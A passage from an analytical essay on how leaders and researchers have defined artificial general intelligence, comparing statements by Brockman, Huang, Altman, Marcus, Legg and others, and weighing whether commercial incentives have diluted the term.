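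The spring threshold explains more of Brockman's move from 70 or 80 percent to "there". At the launch he put most weight on Astra's ability to operate a computer. He recalled that in 2015 OpenAI's founders had imagined an agent that worked from the same screen, keyboard and mouse as a person, and said Astra was the first that felt able to do it. If he had been waiting for a system that could handle nearly any task on a computer, a large improvement in computer use would account for the move without any change of standard. Astra scored about 73 percent on a computer-use test that awards partial credit, so "almost any" is generous, but his claim at the launch is a recognisable version of the one he made in the spring.

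Near the end of the Stratechery interview, he reworded the claim again, saying that the previous model, Astra or the next one might "cross most people's AGI threshold". Earlier in the same interview, he had praised Turing for replacing an undefined question about intelligence with a test. But Turing also called it absurd to settle that question by opinion poll, and a threshold based on what most people think does exactly that.

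Critics replied mainly by pointing to what Astra lacks. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. He is probably right, but Brockman had already said in the spring that AGI would be jagged. They disagree about whether a system with childish gaps can be AGI at all, and finding more gaps won't settle that. Walsh's view fits the older usage of the term, because a machine that fails unpredictably at simple things can't stand in for a person on every problem. Brockman could answer that a company doesn't need its software to do everything an eight-year-old can. That is true of most software, so it may be a reason to buy Astra, but it doesn't show that Astra is general.

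### Jensen Huang's two declarations

Days after the launch, Huang wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived". *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips had trained Astra and that 400,000 more were on the way. This was Huang's second such declaration of the year. In the first, in March, he cited the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

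These claims are hard to reconcile, because Astra can't have brought AGI in September if it already existed in March. Neither claim matches his position in March 2024, when he expected AI to pass any human test within five years. He declared AGI two years later, so either progress was much faster than he expected or he had changed his standard. The 2024 standard at least concerned what AI could do. Popularity is weak evidence of capability, since much simpler software, such as spreadsheets, also has hundreds of millions of users.

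Not everyone in the industry seems to want the earliest possible date for AGI. In the spring, Brockman, whose company makes the models, assessed them more cautiously than Huang, whose company supplies the chips.

Marcus answered Huang with a test. At the end of 2024 he had agreed on ten tasks with Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, as the terms of a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027:

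1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and its characters' motives, and summarise it accurately.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write short biographies and obituaries without making things up.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs that cite no invented cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
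7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, also with little or no help.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, again with little or no help.
10. Turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

To pass, an AI system must succeed at eight of the ten tasks, so it has to complete at least one of the three that require prize-level work. These are writing a book of Pulitzer quality, writing a screenplay of Oscar quality and making a discovery of Nobel quality. Very few people have done any of these, and most of those who have would fail the coding or proof tasks.

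That makes the test much stricter than Marcus's own definition of AGI, which he has kept since May 2023. He defines it as a flexible, general intelligence that is at least about as resourceful and reliable as a person's. He reports that Goertzel and Shane Legg, who gave the field its name, both approved this wording. He also writes that other people have moved their goalposts and he has not. That is true of his definition, but his examples have changed. A list he drew up with the computer scientist Ernest Davis in 2023 included working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, while his ten tasks from 2024 include nothing physical. Critics fault companies for the same omission, but Marcus has no model to sell.

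The test still has an advantage over Huang's declarations, because Marcus and Brundage wrote it before anyone knew the result. Some of its ten tasks already look achievable. Astra has formalised a major proof, and it does very well on short, unfamiliar games. Other tasks depend on judges, who may disagree for years about whether a novel written by a machine deserves a Pulitzer.

### Stricter definitions and other words

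Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, requires AGI to have the full range of human cognitive abilities, a standard he was already using in 2025. Under this definition a jagged system fails, however high its best scores are, which is the opposite of Brockman's position. The word "human" makes the standard ambiguous, because no single person has the full range of abilities that humans have shown. Read strictly, it requires a machine to match Einstein at physics and a great novelist at prose, while a looser reading requires only that the machine have every ability an ordinary mind has.

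Shane Legg, DeepMind's co-founder and chief AGI scientist, splits the term in two. "Minimal AGI" can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. Full AGI can achieve everything human minds can, including the most exceptional work. In November 2026 he gave minimal AGI a 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028, which leaves a 35 percent chance that AI won't meet even the easier standard by the end of 2027, more than a year after Brockman said "we're there".

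Shane Legg's "minimal AGI" applies the name to a lower standard, which one could call a dilution, but he keeps the higher standard too and says which one a forecast is about. His definition has changed a lot since 2007, when he and Hutter published a formula with no human comparison and no threshold.

Another Google executive, vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas, thinks AGI arrived years ago. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* quotes him as saying, "We got AGI when we started to have language." He argues that generality and level of performance are separate, so the first large language models were general even though they were bad at most things. People could ask them to do an open-ended range of tasks that nobody had trained them for. His argument follows from the distinction between breadth and level that the field has made from the start, and it is consistent with what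 he and Peter Norvig wrote in 2023. Marcus objected at the time that the models of 2023 couldn't write a reliable biography or play grandmaster-level chess without illegal moves. Agüera y Arcas could accept both failures, because his definition sets no minimum level. The weakness of this definition is that a system that attempts everything and succeeds at almost nothing would count as AGI.

He also told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, which raises the threshold. Goertzel regards the human level as an arbitrary point that machines will pass. He has used Astra and finds that it does nothing he couldn't do on his own, though it does it faster, and that it lacks a creative spark.

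Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, avoids the term AGI. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he called it imprecise and burdened with science fiction and hype, and wrote of "powerful AI" instead. He meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields that can use a computer as a remote worker does and complete tasks lasting days or weeks on its own. This is a much higher standard than a median co-worker or "human level, in many fields". Readers who treat "powerful AI" and "AGI" as synonyms when comparing the two companies' forecasts will therefore underestimate how strong Amodei's claim is.

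In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, committed the company to building AGI but said he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of it (Hanna and Bender, 2025, *The Myth of AGI*). He considered breadth the important part. By July 2025 he was promising "personal superintelligence" for everyone. Superintelligence usually means AI far above human ability, which is a higher goal than AGI, but he described largely an assistant that knows its user well and helps with that person's aims. In the spring of 2026 Brockman similarly told Kantrowitz that ChatGPT would become "your personal AGI", an AI that looks out for its user and knows a lot about them. Both men used the terms to name a product, which doesn't have to meet a set level of ability.

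### The statements compared

Of these leaders, only Altman clearly replaced a stated definition with one that is easier to meet, and even he had used an easier one before. More often, leaders stop defining AGI but keep using the term.

| Speaker | Date | Definition or standard | Threshold compared with earlier statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | February 2023 | Generally smarter than humans (OpenAI's wording) | Starting point |
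| | September 2023 | A median human co-worker | Fell |
| | December 2024 | None; AGI will "matter much less" | Unstated |
| | February 2025 | Human level in many fields | Below February 2023; close to September 2023 |
| | August 2025 | None; "not a super useful term" | Unstated |
| | Early 2026 | None; "basically" built, then withdrawn | Unstated |
| | August to September 2026 | None; inventing things that matter is "AGI-like" | Unstated, with a hint of a rise |
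| Brockman | Spring 2026 | Almost any intellectual task done on a computer | Rose, by his own account, over five years |
| | September 2026 | Learns from its user and adapts; the reader decides | Unstated |
| Huang | March 2024 | Human tests, 8% better than most people | Starting point |
| | March 2026 | Popularity of AI agents, offered as evidence | Unclear |
| | September 2026 | None | Unstated |
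| Hassabis | 2025 and 2026 | Full range of human cognitive abilities | No clear change |
| Legg | November 2026 | Minimal: what people can typically do. Full: everything human minds can achieve | Split into two stated levels |
| Amodei | October 2024 | "Powerful AI": smarter than a Nobel winner in most relevant fields | Higher than most definitions of AGI, under another name |
| Zuckerberg | January 2024 | No short definition; breadth matters most | Unstated |
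| | July 2025 | "Personal superintelligence" | Unstated, under a grander name |

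## Have commercial incentives diluted the definition?

The charge that commerce has diluted the definition of AGI combines two claims, that the term has become emptier or easier to satisfy and that commercial interests caused the change. Each claim needs its own test, because a definition can loosen for reasons unrelated to money, and a company with a strong motive to loosen it may still leave it alone.

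### Has the term been diluted?

Nobody seems to have published a systematic study of how the meaning of AGI has changed. The nearest substitute is a count of companies that use the term. The Motley Fool's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* (2026) describes a search of documents filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission between January 2023 and October 2026. The search found 29 companies that used "AGI", "superintelligence" or a similar term about their own business, 21 of which had started after June 2025. The count shows that these terms have spread, but it doesn't record what each company meant by them. The evidence for dilution therefore consists of individual definitions, and the answer depends partly on which ones a critic compares.

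The threshold for AGI has fallen mostly in statements by individuals. Within seven months in 2023, Altman went from describing AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans" to comparing it to a median co-worker. Published definitions based on work have become more demanding, from Nilsson's acceptable performance in 2005 to the Forecasting Research Institute's 90th-percentile professional in 2026.

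Definitions of AGI have narrowed from those of Gubrud and Nilsson, which included physical work, to mostly covering only cognitive work or work on a computer. This benefits companies, since office software is much easier to build than a robot that can mend a roof. But people without a commercial interest have also excluded physical work. Turing left out physical skills in 1950, and Marcus, a persistent critic of the companies, dropped working as a competent cook from his list of tests.

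Examples of a company removing a condition are harder to find. Nilsson, Goertzel and Pennachin had asked for the ability to learn. OpenAI's Charter doesn't require it, but it never did, so OpenAI didn't remove the condition. The profit test in the Microsoft contract required neither learning nor generality. But Chollet based his whole definition on learning, and Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind kept it as a requirement.

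Public statements about AGI have become vaguer, as executives who once defined the term now often decline to. Research definitions have become more precise, with percentages, comparison groups and scoring rules that the definitions of 1997 and 2007 lacked, but they contradict each other.

Musser writes that the meaning of AGI has "slipped", and that by some older definitions it arrived several years ago, while by others AI still lacks essential faculties. "Slipped" fits most of this evidence better than "diluted" because it doesn't imply that every change made the term easier to satisfy.

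### How money could change the meaning

Companies can raise more money by promising AGI if they define it loosely. One investor may picture automated offices, another new medicines, and a third a machine smarter than any human. A company that promises AGI can appeal to all three, while one that promises to automate invoicing will probably interest only the first. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that vague technologies attract more varied expectations and survive disappointment better, because their promoters can change the promise. The argument is plausible, but the paper is theoretical and doesn't test whether companies that make vague promises raise more than those that make precise ones.

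Enough money is at stake to give companies a serious motive to dilute the definition. Bloomberg's *Why All the Buzz About AGI?* (2025) reports that US and Chinese technology companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars in the three years after ChatGPT's release, and that AGI went from a fringe idea to a rallying cry in research plans, marketing and policy debates. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, argues that investment in the companies depends heavily on the promise of AGI.

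A sale of shares creates a different incentive, since a company about to go public may gain more by saying AGI has arrived than by saying it is years away. Kagi News' *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its September claim as it prepared for a possible $850 billion flotation. The timing suggests a link but is weak evidence of one, because OpenAI raises money so often that almost any announcement it makes will fall near a deal.

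Executives also talk about AGI more freely than their companies do in filings. Of the 515 companies in the S&P 500 and Nasdaq-100, 437 mentioned AI in their 2026 annual reports, but The Motley Fool found that only Meta used AGI-related language. A company can face lawsuits over misleading statements to investors, so it has a reason to leave a loosely defined term out of its filings. AGI may also have been irrelevant to many of the 515 companies' businesses.

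Nvidia sells chips, so it has an interest in connecting AGI with computing power. When Huang declared in September that AGI had arrived, he also gave the number of Nvidia chips behind GPT-6 Astra. In *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, an article on what would count as AGI's arrival, 吴 (2026) interprets this as implying that large amounts of computing power produce leaps in intelligence. Customers who believe that have a reason to buy more chips. Nvidia also benefits if they expect something better to follow AGI, so it doesn't want AGI to be the final goal.

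There is very little evidence about recruitment. Salvaggio suggests that people who go to work on AGI are self-selected, since few students train for a career they think impossible. Companies would then be hiring people who already believe in the goal, but this doesn't show that talk of AGI attracts them, or that hiring needs have changed anyone's definition.

Regulatory incentives can work in either direction. The prospect of AGI helps companies argue for public support and light rules, especially if AGI might cure diseases or help a country outcompete a rival. But a company that declares AGI has arrived may prompt regulators to ask why it doesn't need a licence.

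These incentives reward different definitions. Investors in an early-stage company may prefer a distant and spectacular AGI, while those buying shares when a company goes public may prefer one that already exists. A term loose enough to describe both suits nearly all of them, and executives' statements most often dilute the definition by making it vaguer.

### The case against the companies

Hanna and Bender make the most direct accusation, that definitions of AGI vary in ways that mainly "suit the economic arrangements" of the people and organisations trying to build it, or the mystique of fringe ideologies. They cite OpenAI's Charter, Zuckerberg's admission that he has no short definition, and the $100 billion profit test. In their view, "AGI" inspires the awe that "AI" did before marketing overused the term.

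Hanna and Bender are most concerned with what this awe allows companies to do. If people believe that a program good at predicting words will soon do science and fix public services, they may accept it as a substitute for funding those services now. Hanna and Bender describe AGI as a cover for abandoning the social contract. They give two examples from 2025: Stargate, a huge American programme of AI data centres, and a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. The House of Representatives passed the ban, but the Senate later removed it. When Stargate was announced, Masayoshi Son, whose company SoftBank was investing in it, said AGI was coming "very, very soon".

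Their examples support the accusation unevenly. The profit test fits it very well, since the number came from investors' returns. The Charter fits less well, because OpenAI was a nonprofit with no product to sell when it wrote the document, and it chose a standard that no system could meet for years. Zuckerberg's remark is vague but doesn't show a motive. Hanna and Bender's account does explain why executives have begun to abandon the term, which a simple story of falling thresholds doesn't. If the word's purpose was to impress people, its promoters would need a new word once it became familiar. Briefly's *AI companies are sick of their favorite buzzword* describes technology chiefs who once promoted AGI "jumping ship" for other names.

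Researchers have made a related case from inside the field. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, identify six "traps" that AGI makes worse:

- illusion of consensus, when people share a word and wrongly assume they share a goal;
- supercharging bad science, when a vague goal makes experiments hard to refute;
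- presuming value-neutrality, when a political or ethical choice looks like a technical one;
- goal lottery, when incentives, circumstances or luck decide which goals people adopt;
- generality debt, when the promise of a flexible tool becomes a reason to postpone hard decisions;
- normalized exclusion, when the people and disciplines affected have no part in setting goals.

The goal lottery bears most directly on commerce. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give the Charter's emphasis on economic value as an example, because a goal can be profitable without being scientifically or socially worthwhile. They say the same of researchers who chase top benchmark scores for money and reputation, and they doubt that even Chollet's ARC puzzles avoid this problem. The illusion of consensus then makes the goal less likely to be questioned. A minister, an investor and an engineer can all agree that AGI should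 be a priority while each pictures a different machine, which leaves the engineers who build it to decide which machine they get.

However, this only partly supports the case for dilution. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to AGI as the field's main goal under any definition, and don't claim that it once had a good definition and lost it. They recommend setting more goals, making them more specific, and having a wider range of people choose them. Two of the sixteen co-authors worked at Google, so researchers at a company that is trying to build AGI evidently don't have to defend the term.

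Marcus thinks the companies abandoned a reasonable definition. He identifies four ways they did this: defining AGI by economic work, defining it by profit, claiming to have achieved it by applying the name to existing systems, and writing about it without defining it. Like other critics, he objects that a collection of systems that each do one job could meet the economic definition. He mocks the profit test by pointing out that the iPhone would have counted as AGI long ago.

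His criticism of each definition is sound, but his chronology is wrong. He presents the economic definition as part of the "mission creep" that followed the wording he prefers, which OpenAI published in February 2023. But the economic definition appeared in OpenAI's Charter in 2018, nearly five years earlier. The profit test is a better example of mission creep, since the companies added it in 2023.

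Machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert makes the opposite criticism in *AGI is what you want it to be* (Interconnects, 2024). He argued that people with different aims had pushed acceptable definitions "towards more advanced capabilities", adding requirements such as agency that the words "artificial general intelligence" don't contain. He defined AGI as an AI system that is generally useful, and was content to call GPT-4 an AGI. He considered OpenAI's definition convenient for OpenAI, but also stricter than the term requires.

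Marcus and Lambert disagree about which way the definition moved, but they are probably describing different changes. Marcus starts from a definition that requires human reliability, so he sees economic and profit tests as lowering the standard. Lambert starts from the literal meaning of "general", so he sees a requirement to outperform humans as an addition. But "generally useful" is a very low standard, since a web browser also meets it.

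### Explanations that don't depend on money

The term had several meanings before large companies adopted it. Goertzel acknowledged in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) that AGI has no broadly accepted precise definition, only a group of closely related ones. Legg and Hutter had collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence alone. When many more people start using a word that already has several meanings, outsiders will notice much more disagreement, even if nobody has changed a definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent dispute over when AGI will arrive to differences in definition.

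Progress itself can make an old ambiguity more visible. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has compared AGI with driving to the Bay Area. "The Bay Area" is a good enough destination from the other side of the country, but near the end of the drive it matters whether the passengers want San Francisco or San Jose, which are about 50 miles apart.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The term was useful while AI was still far from all of them, but Toner thinks current systems have now passed some people's definitions and are well short of others'. This explains why serious people could say in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that AGI existed, while others thought it was a decade away.

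The variety of AGI definitions matters more because AI abilities have improved unevenly. Systems reached expert mathematics before they could reliably run a small shop, so definitions that once seemed interchangeable now give different dates for AGI's arrival. Toner notes that people once expected AI to advance as a child does, from preschool to high school to a doctorate. A machine like that would meet most definitions at roughly the same time. The dates could diverge without any company changing a definition, though a company can still choose whichever definition its product meets.

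Another explanation, from *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), is that people lack a shared definition of AGI because they disagree about what kinds of intelligence and technology are worth having. An economist may care most about labour, a psychologist about mental abilities and a parent about whether a machine can be trusted with a child. More test results won't resolve these differences in values. But values and money aren't fully separate explanations, since a company may emphasise paid work for both reasons.

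Some usage has become stricter. Agüera y Arcas has observed that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, or even consciousness. Musser also quotes Joscha Bach, one of the term's early users, who expects a truly intelligent system to be more compact than a person, to have read far less and to learn much better.

Sceptics have raised thresholds too. Musser recalls that after machines mastered chess, then Go, then conversation, the field moved the boundary each time to keep humans separate from machines. Some of those changes were justified, for the reason Chollet gave about chess, but others may have had more to do with pride. A critic could compare a loose definition from 2007 with a strict one from 2026 and accuse sceptics of inflating the term, just as other critics compare definitions to accuse companies of diluting it.

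### An early claim that AGI had arrived

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig declared AGI achieved in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* in October 2023, well before any large company did. They argued that language models had become general in five ways: they could discuss any topic, perform many kinds of task, handle images or sound as well as text, work in dozens of languages, and learn a new task from instructions or a few examples in the prompt. They compared the models with ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but a programmer could set it to almost any calculation.

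The ENIAC comparison supports their distinction between breadth and level, and learning from a prompt partly meets the 2007 requirement that an AGI learn to solve new problems. Their claim therefore has precedent and doesn't simply lower someone else's standard. But ENIAC's generality had a fairly exact meaning, because its users could specify any calculation as a program and check the result, whereas a language model accepts any request and may fail at it without warning.

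Besides breadth, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed that the models could perform "competently" at nearly any information task that people can do, describe in words and measure. Marcus and his co-author Ernest Davis attacked this claim in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023). It was the weakest part of Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's essay, since the models of 2023 invented sources and made mistakes in simple arithmetic, as the two admitted.

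The authors' interests are a separate matter. Agüera y Arcas was a vice president at Google, where, according to the essay's original author note, he led an organisation working on AI research, products and infrastructure. Norvig had moved to Stanford after serving as Google's director of research. *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2023), an episode of Bender and Hanna's podcast, introduces the claim as a Google vice president's proclamation and calls it "a maze of hype and moving goalposts".

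Agüera y Arcas's job at Google is a good reason to check his argument carefully, but it doesn't refute it. Several details also fit poorly with a sales pitch. The essay credits ChatGPT, Claude and LLaMA alongside Google's Bard, and it rejects a proposal to measure AI by its ability to make a million dollars. Levels of AGI, which Google DeepMind researchers published the same year, rated the same generation of chatbots only "Emerging", so people at the same company reached opposite verdicts. Agüera y Arcas was still defending his verdict in September 2026, so his definition has been more stable than most.

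### What would show that commerce was the cause?

If commercial interests shape definitions, a speaker's definition should favour their interests and change when those interests change. Looking for change is the more informative test, because a chip company's chief executive always has a reason to praise AI, and one enthusiastic statement isn't enough to tell salesmanship from sincere belief.

| Case | Speaker's interest | What happened | Does it fit? |
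|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023–2025 | A late declaration of AGI | Agreed a profit test; Nadella proposed 10% economic growth | Yes |
| Musk's lawsuit | An early date for AGI | Complaint alleged that OpenAI had already reached it | Yes |
| OpenAI, 2025 | An early declaration | Executives discussed one based on a coding agent but didn't make it | Partly |
| Huang, 2024–2026 | Chip sales throughout | Moved from "five years" to "arrived" | Partly; the interest didn't change |
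| Altman, early 2026 | Favourable publicity | Claimed AGI, then withdrew the claim within days | Poorly |
| Microsoft's researchers, 2023 | Employer would lose rights at AGI | Called GPT-4 an early, incomplete AGI | No |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | No product to sell | Said human-level intelligence was here | No |

Definitions of AGI match commercial incentives most closely in disputes where the definition decided who got money or rights. Microsoft and Musk each argued for the threshold that suited their interests, which was high for Microsoft and low for Musk. The match is much weaker outside contracts and courtrooms.

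The paper by Microsoft's researchers is especially hard for the theory to explain. Interconnects pointed out that its grand case for AGI weakened Microsoft's own position, since the company's licence excluded AGI. The researchers may have had interests of their own, such as attention for their research, but these differ from a company's interest in protecting an investment. The *Nature* commentary by Chen and colleagues is another exception. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, its authors were university researchers, including two philosophers.

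Government officials can be as inconsistent about AGI as executives. Salvaggio examined an interview by the journalist Ezra Klein with Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI. During the interview, the description of AGI shifted from doing anything a person can do at a computer, but better, to "extraordinarily capable" systems, then to doing almost any cognitive task, and finally to replacing people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio remarks that calculators and automated telephone switchboards would meet the last description. Buchanan was not selling AGI, although he may have picked up the companies' way of talking about it.

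The end of the AGI clause in April 2026 does not clearly show whether the clause had been driving OpenAI's language. If it had been, claims of AGI should have become rarer afterward, and Brockman's September claim counts against that. But the contract may also have discouraged casual claims, since any public statement about AGI could have started an argument with Microsoft. Siegler sees no remaining downside to using the term for marketing. A critic could therefore have attributed either a claim or silence to the end of the clause. Astra was also a much better model than its predecessors, so even a disinterested speaker might have changed their verdict.

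An explanation that accommodates every outcome needs a larger and fairer sample. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 percent of changes in definition would follow the speaker's interest if commerce were the main cause, and 50 percent would do so by chance if it weren't. Four matching cases out of five would then favour the commercial explanation by

$$\frac{0.8^4 \times 0.2}{0.5^5} \approx 2.6$$

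Someone who began with even odds should end up about 72 percent confident. With 16 matches out of 20, the ratio would be about 47, and the same person should be about 98 percent confident. That calculation assumes the cases are independent and nobody chose them because they matched. Critics tend to collect the striking ones, so a simple count overstates the evidence.

A proper study could fix much of this. Researchers would collect every dated definition from a fixed set of companies, universities and public bodies, hide the speakers' names, and have several people rate each definition's threshold, scope, conditions and precision. They could then check whether the ratings changed after a funding round, a new contract or a change of employer, and compare them with ratings for speakers who had none of these events.

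### Keep the term, define it or drop it?

The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that some concepts are "essentially contested". People argue endlessly about what counts as art or democracy, for example, because they use the words to praise as well as to describe. Better evidence doesn't end the argument, because they disagree about what deserves the praise.

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones finds several of Gallie's features in AGI. The term expresses praise, combines several abilities, changes as new cases appear, and has rival users who know that others define it differently. He leaves open whether AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions, in particular whether the rivals all accept a common example. There is no machine that almost everyone calls AGI, as there are paintings that almost everyone calls art. The obvious substitute is the human mind,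 but Goertzel and Pennachin preferred to leave it out of their definition.

If AGI is contested in this way, it is hard to argue that the term as a whole has been diluted, because that assumes it had a correct original definition. The charge still applies to a speaker who promises AGI under one definition and claims success under another. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that disagreement can be healthy. They cite the view that privacy is an essentially contested concept, and that arguing about it lets the idea adapt to new technology. However, people writing a contract or a law have to choose a definition before the argument is settled.

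Whoever makes that choice gains some power over when a company can say it has reached AGI. Aguilera Briones therefore proposes asking who wrote a definition, who profits from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can verify the result and who may revise the wording. For most of the AGI clause's existence, OpenAI held several of these roles. A definition can be correct even if its author has a stake in it, but the paper compares such a definition to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates, which would deserve suspicion even if its technical content were good.

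Toner would drop the term AGI and name the specific development that matters. People worried about runaway progress could talk about fully automated AI research, those worried about permanent job losses could talk about AI as adaptable as a person, and those worried about human survival could talk about AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. Each is easier to argue about than AGI because it is tied to a reason for caring about it.

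AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* argues that AGI marks no sudden change in AI systems or their effects on the world, so a company's declaration that it had reached AGI would have no implications for businesses, policymakers or safety. Microsoft was an obvious exception when the essay appeared in 2025, because it could have lost valuable rights under a contract clause if OpenAI had declared AGI. That clause is now gone, which makes the argument stronger. 吴 reports a similar view from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who expects AGI to blend into existing growth so that people may not find a turning point even in hindsight.

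The main argument for keeping the term AGI is that better definitions could solve most of these problems. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues credit Morris and colleagues with separating disagreements that other definitions hide, but they still reject the argument, partly because "intelligence" and "general" carry so much cultural weight that even a careful definition will feed hype. That is a stronger reason to avoid the term in a funding bill or a headline than in a research paper that states its tests and threshold in full.

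Dropping the term "AGI" wouldn't remove the incentives either. Toner suggests "superintelligence" for people who want one name for AI far beyond today's. She accepts that it is just as fuzzy, but thinks it is still distant enough to be useful. Zuckerberg was already using it in 2025 for something close to a personal assistant. Companies can loosen a new term in the same ways as the old one, and they may do so faster now that they have had practice.

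Todd's more practical rule is that definitions exist to help people identify important concepts. By that rule, one person could call a current model an AGI to emphasise its breadth, while another could reserve the name for a system that employers would prefer to a human for almost any job. Both uses are legitimate as long as each speaker says which one they mean and doesn't treat evidence of a model's breadth as proof that it meets the second definition.
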